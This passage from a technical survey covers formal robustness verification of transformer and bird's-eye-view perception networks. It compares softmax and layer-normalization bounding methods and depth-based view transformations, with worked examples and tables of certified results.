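Without the constraint p₁ + p₂ = 1, p₂ ranges from 0 to 1. With it, the terms 0.1e₂ and 0.2e₃ must cancel, so e₃ = −e₂/2. Then e₃ stays within [−0.5, 0.5], and p₂ ranges only from 0.1 to 0.9.

Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous best. That figure is for DeepT as a whole and doesn't isolate the constraint's contribution.

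Linear bounds can use the constraint too. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, a verifier for networks that read text in photographs, replace one weight with 1 minus all the others. If weight k is the one replaced, the output becomes

Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ = vₖ + Σⱼ pⱼ(vⱼ − vₖ)

In the example, choosing a key with value −1 cancels the terms of all other keys with that value. The output is then −1 plus twice the total weight on the +1 keys. That total is at least 0.068, so the output is at least −0.86. Choosing a key with value +1 would give a lower bound of −6.4, which is looser than the bound without the constraint.

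| Lower bound on the output | Scores in [−1, 1] | Scores in [−0.1, 0.1] |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interval for each weight | −3.6 | −0.20 |
| Same intervals, weights sum to one | −0.86 | −0.18 |
| Exact minimum over the score box | −0.76 | −0.10 |

The constraint removes most of the error when the score intervals are wide and very little when they are narrow. A +1 key has its smallest weight only if every other score is at its upper end, including the scores of the other +1 keys. Those keys then cannot have their smallest weights, but the bound still uses those weights.

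Shared noise terms preserve some of these relations without an explicit constraint. The Chebyshev paper subtracts one weight from another while both still depend on the same noise terms, so the bound on the difference reflects that one weight tends to fall when the other rises. The paper calls this the first sound treatment of softmax on sets, but DeepT had one in 2021.

### Curved bounds

Wei and colleagues worked on a different source of error. When a verifier draws a straight line at every step, each line has to cover a range that the previous lines have already widened. In DeepT's form of softmax, each difference between two scores in the example lies in [−2, 2]. The repaired tangent to the exponential falls to 0 at −2, so adding 4,223 such tangents gives 0 at the low end. The denominator's lower bound is therefore 1, although its true minimum is about 573. The upper line for the reciprocal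 then has to start from 1/1 = 1. When all scores are equal, the resulting upper bound on a weight is 0.90, while the true weight is 0.00024.

Wei and colleagues keep the curves and combine them first. A sum of exponentials is already convex, so it can serve as its own lower bound, and its true minimum replaces the poor one from the tangents. This gives their exponential-reciprocal bounds. Their second pair of bounds starts from the logarithm of the weight,

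log pᵢ = −log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)

and exponentiates at the end. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is also convex, and it bends much less than the sum itself.

The next table gives the bounds on one weight in the example when all scores are 0, as multiples of the true weight.

| Bounds on one weight | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant interval | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| Straight line at every step | 0.27 | 3,800 |
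| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.27 | 6.5 |
| Logarithmic | 0.65 | 3.8 |

Wei and colleagues prove that the exponential-reciprocal bounds are never looser than the step-by-step lines, and that the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the exponential-reciprocal one. They could prove the second result for the lower bounds only when there are two keys. In their simulations, the step-by-step upper bound was at least ten times worse than a constant bound when the weight was small, as almost every weight is when a query has thousands of keys.

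CROWN needs planes, so for attention layers the new method uses the tangent plane to each curve at the midpoint of the score box. It makes one linear approximation at the end, whereas the older method made one at each step. The tests used three small attention networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 500 test images. At a perturbation radius of 5/256, the certified rate for the middle network rose from 30.0 to 71.6 per cent. At 6/256, the rate for the largest network rose from 1.6 to 11.6 per cent. On a transformer trained on film reviews, the best of the new planes never gained more than 2.2 percentage points. No version was best on every test. The best overall certified 2,572 of the 4,500 MNIST cases, and running all four methods certified 2,628.

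These bounds still apply to each weight separately, so even the logarithmic ones would allow the weights in the example to add up to anything from 0.65 to 3.8 when all scores are 0.

### Planes that depend on all scores at once

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds softmax without breaking it into steps. A weight increases with its own score and decreases with every other score, so its maximum over the score box is at a known corner. GaLileo's upper plane passes through that corner. In the direction of each score, the plane's slope is either the slope of softmax at the corner or its average slope along the edge of the box, whichever is smaller in absolute value. GaLileo constructs the lower plane in the same way, starting from the corner where the weight is smallest. Each slope takes only a few operations to compute, whereas extending the older case-by-case rules to n scores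 could require up to 3ⁿ cases.

The published formulas are not sound, however. Take three scores, with s₁ = 0 and both s₂ and s₃ in [0, 2]. The first weight is largest, 1/3, when all scores are 0. The slope at that corner is 1/9 in each direction, which is slightly less than the average slope of 0.113 along each edge. The upper plane is therefore

p₁ ≤ 1/3 − (s₂ + s₃)/9

At s₂ = s₃ = 2, the upper plane gives −0.11, which is below the actual weight of 0.063. The lower plane fails in a two-score example with s₁ in [0, 2] and s₂ in [−2, 0], where it rises to 1.26 even though a weight cannot exceed 1. The published proof reduces the problem to one score at a time, which fails because the effects of several scores on a weight are not additive.

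GaLileo's experimental results therefore count as certificates only if the code differs from the formulas, and *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reports that the code is not public. GaLileo's abstract claims radii up to 3.24 times those of the 2020 method at similar speed. The largest ratio in the published comparison is 2.91, for a six-layer Yelp model, and three-layer models on film reviews gained at most 9 per cent. Each result comes from ten sentences. A zonotope version had larger radii than DeepT at three and twelve layers but mostly smaller ones at six.

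Zhang and colleagues also ran GaLileo on small vision transformers for MNIST. The average radius for pixel-wise changes was 0.00068 with two layers, 0.000032 with three and 0.0000098 with four. All three are smaller than one brightness step, which is 1/255, or 0.0039.

### The exact minimum over a score box

All the methods so far bound the weights first and multiply by the values afterwards. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi reverse this order. When CROWN works backward from the margin and reaches an attention layer, it already has a coefficient cⱼ for each key, which measures how much weight on that key helps or hurts the margin. The verifier therefore needs only one number:

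minimum over the score box of  Σⱼ cⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

They prove that this minimum can be computed exactly by checking K + 1 candidates, where K is the number of keys. If the keys are sorted so that c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ c_K, candidate m has the first m scores at their upper bounds and the rest at their lower bounds, for m = 0, 1, …, K.

The proof has two parts. Write yⱼ = exp(sⱼ) and hold every score except sᵢ fixed. With A for the sum of the other cⱼyⱼ and D for the sum of the other yⱼ, the objective and its slope in yᵢ are

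(cᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + D),  slope = (cᵢD − A) / (yᵢ + D)²

The numerator of the slope does not contain yᵢ, so the slope never changes sign. We can therefore move sᵢ to one end of its range without increasing the objective. Doing this for all K keys leads to a corner of the box. This reduction to corners is a classical result, but the box has 2^K corners.

The second part reduces them to K + 1. Let ρ be the minimum of the objective, which is a weighted average of the coefficients cⱼ. At the minimum, extra weight on a coefficient below ρ would lower the average, and extra weight on one above ρ would raise it. So every key with cⱼ < ρ must have its score at the upper end of its range, and every key with cⱼ > ρ must have its score at the lower end. The scores of keys with cⱼ = ρ make no difference. When the keys are sorted by cⱼ, a single cut separates the two groups, and there are K + 1 places to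 cut.

The algorithm, called Vertex-Softmax, follows directly:

1. Sort the keys by coefficient.
2. Exponentiate both ends of every score interval, after subtracting the largest upper end so that no number overflows.
3. Compute running totals of the upper exponentials from the left and of the lower ones from the right, both with and without the coefficients.
4. Form the K + 1 ratios from these totals and return the smallest.

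For three keys with coefficients −1, 0 and 2 and all scores in [−1, 1], the four candidates are 0.33, −0.57, −0.34 and 0.33, so the minimum is −0.57. The camera example has 4,225 candidates. The smallest is m = 2,112, which puts the scores of all −1 keys at +1 and those of all +1 keys at −1:

(e⁻¹ − e) / (e⁻¹ + e) = −0.76

The running time grows like K log K because most of it is spent sorting. The theorem holds wherever fixed coefficients multiply the outputs of a softmax, including the softmax over depths in some view transformations.

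Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi combine this step with CROWN to verify a network, and call the result Vertex-CROWN. CROWN supplies the score intervals. The coefficients depend on the values, and therefore on the input, so CROWN also supplies a lower bound on each coefficient. Using lower bounds is safe because the weights are never negative. Vertex-CROWN then solves each query's problem exactly and adds up the results.

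### How much the exact step helps

The clearest gains are on classifiers with a single attention layer and a linear output. These are certified rates among correctly classified MNIST images:

| Task | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 against 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 against 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 against 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
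| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

At ε = 0.03, replacing only the softmax relaxation raised the certified rate from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent for the two-digit model, but only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent for the ten-digit model. The ten-digit model's average bound on the margin improved from −30.8 to −7.4, still far below zero. That model also classifies fewer images correctly, 87.5 per cent against 99.2 per cent for the two-digit model.

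For full transformer blocks without layer normalization, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute both the CROWN and the Vertex-CROWN bound for each rival class and keep the better one. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, this raised the certified rate from 45.6 to 48.4 per cent at ε = 0.01, from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent at 0.02, and from 0 to 5.8 per cent at 0.03. For a smaller block, the rate rose from 9.6 to 25.2 per cent at 0.02. Misclassified images count as failures, and the larger model classified only 70.8 per cent of images correctly. On a grey version of CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, the rate at ε = 0.01 rose from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent, and the model's accuracy was 34.6 per cent.

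The exact step takes about 0.0002 seconds per image, but preparing its inputs takes much longer. On a full MNIST block, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone.

Vertex-CROWN also did well against slower methods on very small synthetic attention blocks. With four keys and ε = 0.05, it certified 62.5 per cent of 24 cases in 0.03 seconds each. CROWN with optimized slopes certified 50 per cent in 1.5 seconds each, and branch and bound also certified 50 per cent, in 268 seconds each. On one block with a residual connection, CROWN with optimized slopes certified more cases than Vertex-CROWN at ε = 0.03 (41.0 against 33.7 per cent) but fewer at ε = 0.05 (6.7 against 16.3 per cent).

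The sweep over the number of keys is especially relevant to BEV networks, which have far more keys than any of these models. It used 600 synthetic cases at each size, with ε = 0.02 and score boxes from interval arithmetic. The last column in the table below is the sum of two reported averages, the lower bound and its gap to the strongest attack.

| Keys | Certified, Wei and colleagues' bounds | Certified, exact softmax | Average lower bound, exact softmax | Average margin under attack |
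|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.7% | −0.43 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | −0.53 | 0.01 |

The certified rate reaches zero at 32 keys even though softmax is exact, and looser bounds only partly explain this. Between 4 and 128 keys, the gap between the bound and the best attack grew from 0.46 to 0.54, while the margin remaining after attack fell from 0.25 to almost zero, so the larger synthetic cases had little robustness to certify. On MNIST, the trained model with 49 tokens had higher certified rates than the one with 16. The sweep therefore does not establish that certification must fail with many keys, though nobody has yet shown it succeeding with thousands.

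### What a score box leaves out

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can improve on their bound if it uses only the coefficients and the score intervals. These inputs do not determine which scores in the box the network can produce, so the bound must hold for all of them, including the scores at which the minimum occurs. In the camera example, no such method can prove a lower bound above −0.76.

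A better bound needs information that the intervals do not contain, such as how the scores move relative to each other. Softmax's output does not change when the same amount is added to every score. If a perturbation in the camera example raised or lowered all 4,224 scores together, every weight would stay at 1/4,224 and the output would stay at 0. The score intervals would still be [−1, 1], and the best bound from them would still be −0.76. Ataei gives a quantitative version of this fact, in which the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and the smallest change in score. When scores share a query, their changes can have a large common part, which has no effect on the weights but widens every interval.

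Bounds also loosen when a method ignores how scores and values vary together. Suppose one pixel e, ranging over [−1, 1], sets both the score and the value of one key, and a second key has score 0 and value 0. The output is e / (1 + exp(−e)), which never falls below −0.27 because the first key gets its lowest weight when its value is lowest. A method that treats the score and value as separate intervals has to combine a value of −1 with a score of +1, which gives a lower bound of −0.73.

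Ataei proves for a two-key case of the same kind that this second error matters even at small perturbation radii. The error of any bound from separate intervals shrinks only in proportion to the radius. The output's range shrinks at the same rate, so the error stays a fixed fraction of that range. Ataei's conic program, which links scores to values, has an error that shrinks with the square of the radius.

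Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that, on a tiny network with one query, the bound was still 0.205 too low after the exact softmax step. Treating the scores as independent accounted for 0.048 of this error, and bounding the values separately accounted for the other 0.157. In another tiny network with a ReLU layer after the attention, relaxing that layer alone loosened the bound by 0.625.

They attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax, while Ataei attributes it to the query-key product. The two positions are compatible. Older relaxations of softmax lost a lot of precision, as the MNIST results show, but computing exact bounds over a box of scores takes little more work than a sort. It is harder to determine which scores and values can occur together. On GPT-2 small, Ataei's conic program took a median of 22 seconds for one head with 5 tokens and 382 seconds with 13.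 Its basic form needs a square matrix with 193 rows per token, or about 815,000 rows for 4,224 keys.

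## Layer normalization and the build-up of error over layers

Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of a token's entries, which depends on the input. A verifier can easily end up with a lower bound of almost zero on this standard deviation, which makes the upper bound on the output very large. Softmax also divides by a quantity that depends on the input, but that quantity is a sum of exponentials, so it is always positive. Most published transformer verifiers are tested on networks that leave out layer normalization's division, which avoids the problem.

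### One divisor for every coordinate

A verifier handles the formula for layer normalization one operation at a time. It first subtracts the mean from each of the token's d entries, which gives the deviations uᵢ = xᵢ − μ. This step and the final scaling and shift are linear, so they add no error. Between them, the verifier averages the squared deviations to get the variance σ², then divides each deviation by the square root of σ² plus a tiny constant c, which gives zᵢ = uᵢ / √(σ² + c). The 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues encloses the square, the square root and the reciprocal between straight lines, then bounds the product of the reciprocal and uᵢ with the planes it uses in attention.

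The square causes most of the trouble. Its linear lower bound must not drop below zero, because a square root follows. If a deviation can be either positive or negative, the only valid linear bound is the constant 0, so that coordinate adds nothing to the lower bound on the variance.

As an example, suppose each entry of the token (3, 1, −1, −3) can move by up to r. Before any change, the mean is 0, the variance is 5, and the first normalized coordinate is z₁ = 1.34. Each entry's deviation from the mean can move by up to 1.5r. The table compares the true range of z₁ with the bounds from computing separate intervals for the numerator and the denominator, with c = 0.00001.

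| r | Lower bound on the variance | z₁ from separate intervals | True range of z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 0.77 to 2.34 | 1.09 to 1.53 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.41 to 4.24 | 0.82 to 1.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 to 1,897 | 0 to 1.73 |

At r = 2 each deviation can reach zero, so the lower bound on the variance is zero and only c prevents a division by zero. The true minimum variance is 0.5, because the first and last entries stay at least 2 apart. Even with that minimum, the upper bound on z₁ would be 6/√0.5, or 8.5, since the largest numerator is 6. But the numerator reaches 6 only for the token (5, −1, −3, −5), whose variance is 14, so z₁ is 1.60 there. The bound is loose because the numerator and denominator depend on the same entries, and bounding them separately ignores this.

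### A limit that always holds

The squares of the normalized coordinates add up to dσ²/(σ² + c), which is never more than d. So the normalized vector is never longer than √d, whatever the input. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 method uses polynomial zonotopes, sharpen this for single coordinates. The coordinates sum to zero, so the other d − 1 must sum to −zₖ, and their squares then add up to at least zₖ²/(d − 1). This gives

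zₖ² + zₖ²/(d − 1) ≤ d,  so  |zₖ| ≤ √(d − 1)

With four coordinates, the limit is 1.73, which is the true maximum in the last row of the table. A verifier can apply this limit with almost no extra computation and replace 1,897 with 1.73.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on a two-layer synthetic transformer, averaging the width of the output bounds over three inputs. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the limit cut the average width from 4,481 to 8.3. At 0.01, the average width was 1.10 with or without the limit.

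They correctly conclude that bounds at the outputs of layer normalization no longer loosen with depth. But the limit on these outputs is the same for every image, so it can't by itself prove that the network classifies a particular image correctly, unless the network gives the same answer to all images. In their test, the width with the limit alone rose only from 7.3 to 8.3 as the radius grew from 0.02 to 0.1, which suggests that the bounds had mostly stopped depending on the perturbation. The limit is also loose for tokens with many coordinates. With d = 256, it allows every coordinate to reach 16, although only one can do so at a time and their root mean square is 1.

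The result also assumes that each block ends with a normalization. Vision transformers that instead normalize the input to each step leave the running sum of the residual additions unnormalized.

### Expanding around the clean input

For small perturbations, there is a better way to keep the numerator and denominator together. Zhang and colleagues treat layer normalization as one function and expand it around the centre of the input set. Leaving out the scale γ, its matrix of first derivatives is

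J = (1/σ) (I − 11ᵀ/d − zzᵀ/d)

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. The second term removes any change that shifts all entries equally, and the third removes any change that only stretches the deviations. Neither kind of change affects the output.

In the four-coordinate example, the first row of J is (0.30, −0.40, −0.10, 0.20) divided by 2.24. At r = 0.5, the expansion puts z₁ between 1.12 and 1.57, a range almost as narrow as the true one of 1.09 to 1.53. The true minimum lies slightly below the estimated range, so a verifier must add a curvature term to get a valid bound. That term grows with the square of the perturbation and shrinks with the cube of σ. At r = 2, the expansion without the curvature term gives 0.45 to 2.24, while the true range is 0 to 1.73.

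This helps reconcile two opposite judgements. Zhang and colleagues call the error from layer normalization negligible and softmax the main source, while in 2020 Shi and colleagues found the standard form so damaging that they removed the division. The expansion is accurate while the bounds on the deviations are narrow compared with σ. Layer normalization becomes a serious problem once the bounds are about as wide as σ, either because the perturbation is large or because earlier layers have widened the bounds.

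### Networks without the division

Shi and colleagues replaced layer normalization in their 2020 models with γ(x − μ) + β, which is linear. They trained small sentiment classifiers with the standard form, with this modified form and with no normalization, and certified a change to one word in ten test sentences. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the answer, which gives an upper limit on the radius. These are the averages for one-layer models on Yelp reviews, with an ℓ2 ball:

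| Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| No division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.905 | 49% |

The certified radius is 25 times larger without the division, and the ratio is about 370 times larger. The ratio is probably the fairer comparison, because these models normalize the word vectors right after the embedding layer. A standard model can therefore have much longer word vectors, and so larger distances between words, without any effect on its answers.

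The accuracies barely differ, and on film reviews the modified models did slightly better than the standard ones. But these models had only one or two layers, so the experiment doesn't show that a deep vision transformer could be trained without the division. One reason for the division, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), is that normalizing the tokens before attention keeps queries and keys from taking extreme values.

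Later work, including the BuFFeT and Vertex-CROWN tests, mostly left out the division. The two vision transformers in the field's annual competition use batch normalization, which computes the mean and variance of each feature over many training examples. These values are fixed after training, so the operation is linear and merges into the neighbouring weight matrices. The α,β-CROWN team replaced layer normalization with batch normalization for *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), and the networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still use it.

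Some transformers outside verification also use batch normalization. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) tests one, EfficientViT, which uses batch normalization for speed. But batch normalization isn't a general substitute for layer normalization. *IBNorm* (2025), a paper on new normalization methods, reports that layer normalization performs much better on standard vision transformers, although it prints no figures for batch normalization there. It reports the reverse for convolutional networks. Normalization therefore causes little trouble in verifying a BEV network with a ResNet backbone until the transformer layers, while with a Swin backbone it causes trouble from the start.

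A few tests may include full layer normalization. In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested branch and bound on four vision transformers with one or two layers, and they list squares and square roots among the networks' operations. Trained batch normalization needs neither, so these networks appear to divide by a standard deviation that depends on the input. DeepT proved at most one instance on each network, but the test set excluded every instance that plain CROWN could already prove.

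Root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm) is a common simplification of layer normalization that divides each entry by the root mean square of all entries, without first subtracting the mean. It barely reduces accuracy. *IBNorm* reports 78.19 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for a small vision transformer with RMSNorm, against 78.25 per cent with layer normalization. RMSNorm makes verification little easier, because all entries still share a divisor whose lower bound can be near zero. The limit on a single normalized entry also rises slightly, from √(d − 1) to √d.

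A function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as tanh with a fixed scale, would be much easier to verify than layer normalization. No coordinate would affect another at that step, and verifiers already have linear bounds for tanh. The network would have to be trained with this function from the beginning.

### How bounds widen from block to block

At each residual addition, interval bounds add the widths of a step's input and output, even if the two partly cancel. If x lies in [−1, 1] and a step returns −0.5x, the sum is 0.5x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], but interval bounds give [−1.5, 1.5]. After six such additions, the true range is ±0.016 and the interval bound is ±11.4. Linear bounds handle this example exactly because the step is linear. In a real block, they capture the relation between input and output only to the extent that the relaxations of attention preserve it.

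The relaxations also get worse as their inputs get wider, and the error in a product grows like the square of the width. A simple model shows what this does over many blocks. Let each block double the width w of its input and add a relaxation error of w². The new width is 2w + w², and after k blocks it is

(1 + w₀)^(2ᵏ) − 1

where w₀ is the width at the start.

| Blocks | Doubling only, w₀ = 0.01 | With relaxation error, w₀ = 0.01 | With relaxation error, w₀ = 0.005 |
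|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 2.56 | 11.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 26,600 | 164 |

The relaxation error hardly matters for the first few blocks, then becomes dominant within two or three blocks. Halving the perturbation radius delays this by only one block. The constants in a real network are different, but the model explains why a method can look nearly exact on one layer and fail completely on four.

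Zhang and colleagues measured the width of the bounds inside their two-layer synthetic transformer at a radius of 0.05. Without the constraints on softmax and layer normalization, the first attention step widened the bounds from 0.10 to 0.78, and they narrowed to 0.29 by the end of the first block. The second attention step then widened them to 6.64, a factor of 23, compared with about 8 in the first. With the constraints, the width after the second attention step was 2.92. Layer normalization narrowed the bounds in both blocks, so it did not cause the growth at this radius.

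The clearest measurements of the effect of depth come from the 2020 sentiment classifiers of Shi and colleagues, in the version whose layer normalization omits the division by the standard deviation. The table gives average radii for ℓ2-bounded changes to one word.

| Model | Nearest word that changes the answer | Certified, linear bounds | Certified, interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 1.005 | 0.483 | 0.00031 |
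| Yelp, 2 layers | 1.103 | 0.149 | 0.00000022 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 1.090 | 0.072 | 0.00000000071 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.658 | 0.454 | 0.00027 |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.628 | 0.315 | 0.00000038 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.590 | 0.173 | 0.00000000067 |

Each added layer reduced the radius from linear bounds by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2, and the radius from interval bounds by a factor of 300 to 1,400. The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed, so most of the decline probably comes from looser bounds rather than weaker networks. This isn't certain, because a change that matches no real word could flip the answer at a much smaller distance.

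Standard layer normalization makes the ratio of the certified radius to the distance of the nearest harmful word fall faster with depth. On Yelp, going from one layer to two reduced this ratio by a factor of 8 with standard layer normalization, and by a factor of about 3.5 when the normalization left out the division by the standard deviation.

Bounding the layers one after another may be the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test of the most-attended token on a four-layer synthetic transformer, and layer-by-layer propagation could not verify any cases in the last two layers. They then expanded the whole stack of earlier blocks around the clean input in one step, as they do for a single normalization. At every layer, the share of cases they verified this way was within 7.5 percentage points of the share that attacks failed to change.

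This second result is not a proof, because it relies on the same kind of sampled error estimate as Zhang and colleagues' other results for later layers, here from 30 points. They also derive a proven bound and argue that the method is sound because this bound is larger than the estimate. But the true error could exceed the estimate and still be within the bound. On the same four-layer transformer, the estimate, including its safety margin, was at most 1.33 per cent of the proven bound, so a real certificate would have to allow for an error at least 75 times larger. The experiment suggests that attention in these small networks stays fairly stable with depth, and that existing proof methods fail to capture this stability.

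## Moving image features to the ground plane with predicted depth

Some BEV networks move image features to the ground plane by predicting a depth for each one. This view transformation is easier to verify than attention because it has no queries and keys to multiply. Projecting the features onto the ground plane is also linear if the camera calibration is fixed, but becomes discontinuous if the calibration can vary.

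### From a pixel to a grid cell

*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) introduced the method. The method needs each camera's calibration, meaning its focal length, its image centre, and its position and orientation on the car.

1. A backbone turns each image into a coarse grid of positions. For each position p, the network outputs a feature vector cₚ and one score for each of D possible depths.
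2. Softmax turns the D scores into depth weights that add up to 1.
3. The network makes D copies of the feature vector, one per depth, and multiplies each copy by the weight for its depth. This is the outer product of the weights and the features.
4. The calibration gives every copy a place in 3D. A copy from image column u at depth d lies d(u − x_c)/f to the side of the camera's axis, where f is the focal length in pixels and x_c the image centre.
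5. Each copy goes to the grid cell it lies in, whatever its height, and the network adds up all the copies in a cell.

With αₚ,d for the weight of depth d at position p, the content of grid cell g is

B_g = Σ αₚ,d cₚ,  summing over all pairs (p, d) that land in g

If the network is sure of the depth, almost the whole feature ends up in one cell. Otherwise it spreads along the ray.

Philion and Fidler used images of 128 × 352 pixels, depths from 4 to 45 metres in steps of 1 metre, and a grid of 200 × 200 cells. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *BEVDet*, adopted the same view transformation for detecting objects in 3D. These are the sizes that follow from the settings of a small and a large version of BEVDet:

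| | BEVDet-Tiny | BEVDet-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 256 × 704 | 640 × 1600 |
| Positions per camera | 16 × 44 | 40 × 100 |
| Depths, from 1 to 60 m | 59 | 118 |
| Copies from six cameras | 249,216 | 2,832,000 |
| Numbers in each copy | 64 | 64 |
| BEV grid | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 |

BEVDet-Tiny therefore produces about 16 million numbers in step 3 and adds them up into about 1 million in step 5.

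*BEVDepth* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) changes this design in three ways. It trains the depth weights on distances measured by lidar, a laser scanner, which does not change the network's operations. It also feeds the calibration into the part that predicts depth, where the calibration rescales the image features. Finally, it adds convolutions between steps 3 and 5 that can move a misplaced feature along its ray.

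### Which steps loosen the bounds

When the calibration is fixed, the destination of every copy is known before any image arrives, so steps 4 and 5 amount to multiplying by a fixed matrix of zeros and ones. Linear relaxation and zonotopes add no error in this multiplication. The rescaling in BEVDepth adds none either, because its factors depend only on the calibration and are therefore constant.

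Steps 2 and 3, the depth softmax and its product with the features, make the bounds loose. They cause the same problems as the softmax and products in attention, but on a smaller scale. BEVDet-Tiny has one softmax for each of its 4,224 image positions, but each covers only 59 depths, and the scores come directly from a convolutional network.

Bounding each depth weight separately drops the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose one image position has weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for three neighbouring cells along its ray. Let a perturbation move each depth score by up to 1 and one entry of the feature vector vary between 0.8 and 1.2.

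| Cell | Depth weight | Weight times feature |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.03 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.78 |
| Middle | 0.17 to 0.92 | 0.13 to 1.10 |
| Far | 0.03 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.78 |
| Sum of the separate bounds | 0.23 to 2.21 | 0.19 to 2.66 |
| True sum | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The separate bounds allow the feature to appear at more than half strength in all three cells at once, or to almost vanish from all of them. The BEV encoder's first convolution combines neighbouring cells, so the error carries into the next layer. A verifier then has to rule out the vanishing feature to prove that a parked car stays on the map, and the extra copies to prove that an empty lane stays empty.

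The interval widths of the copies in a cell also add up, and cells close to the car receive the most copies. If the feature columns of BEVDet-Tiny's six images cover the full circle evenly, a cell 5 metres away receives about 86 copies and a cell 40 metres away receives about 11. If every copy had equally wide bounds, the nearby cell's bounds would be about eight times as wide as the distant cell's.

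The exact softmax step of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi fits this problem well. A verifier working backward from the margin has a coefficient for every number in every grid cell. For a fixed feature vector, these combine into one coefficient per depth, and the position's effect on the margin is the average of these 59 coefficients under the depth weights. Checking 60 candidates then gives the exact minimum of this effect over all scores within their intervals. If the features vary too, the verifier can use a lower bound on each coefficient, as it does in attention. In the example, if a filter adds only the near and middle cells and the feature is fixed at 1, separate bounds on the two cells allow a result of up to 1.57, while the exact maximum is 0.97.

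BEVDepth's extra convolutions would complicate verification. Convolution is linear, but networks usually put a ReLU after each one, and then the effect on the margin is no longer a simple average under the depth weights. The convolutions raised mean average precision (mAP), the standard detection score, only from 31.4 to 32.2 per cent, so a network built for verification could omit them with little loss of accuracy. None of the three papers computes certified bounds, so it is unknown how much the exact softmax step would improve them on a trained depth network.

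### Networks that do not predict depth

*Simple-BEV* (Harley, Fang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the depth softmax. It divides the space around the car into 200 × 8 × 200 boxes, with eight height levels, and projects the centre of each box into every image. The network computes a feature at that point by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest features in which the weights depend only on where the centre lands. If two cameras cover the same box, the network averages their features. It then stacks the eight levels, which gives 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per ground cell, and a convolution reduces them to 128.

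With the calibration fixed, all the weights in this procedure are constants, so the whole view transformation is linear. It adds no relaxation error.

Harley and colleagues compared several view transformations in otherwise identical networks. The task was to mark the area covered by vehicles, and the score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their union. Predicted depth scored 44.4 per cent, and spreading each feature evenly along its ray scored 43.1. Their own fixed sampling scored 47.4, and only a version of deformable attention, which learns where to sample, did better, at 48.9. Predicted depth did slightly better than fixed sampling close to the car but worse further away, partly because it projects few copies of the image features into distant cells, and sometimes none.

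Philion and Fidler had found the opposite order. In their tests, predicted depth scored 32.1 per cent on cars, and an older network that collects features without using depth scored 29.7 per cent. The later comparison is more informative about the view transformation, because it matched image resolution, batch size and backbone, and all its scores were higher than those in the papers that introduced the methods.

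Li and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the same choice, though for a different purpose. They replaced a basic detector's predicted depth weights with random ones and kept these frozen during training and testing. Multiplying the features by frozen weights is a linear operation.

| Depth weights | mAP |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the network | 28.2% |
| Random and frozen, spread over several depths | 24.5% |
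| Random and frozen, one depth per position | 17.6% |
| Measured by lidar | 47.0% |

Removing the nonlinearity cost only 3.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that a detector can work as long as some of the feature reaches the correct depth. But that loss is relative to their basic detector, which predicted depth badly. Relative to BEVDepth, which has a well-trained depth network and reached 32.2 per cent from single frames, the loss is 7.7 points. The case for doing without predicted depth is therefore stronger for map segmentation than for detection.

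The rest of the network can still be hard to verify when the view transformation is linear. Fixed sampling copies each image feature to every box along its ray, and the BEV encoder must separate the correctly placed copy from the others, which moves some of the difficulty into the encoder's ReLUs. Simple-BEV also uses instance normalization just before the view transformation. Like layer normalization, it is hard to bound because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the image.

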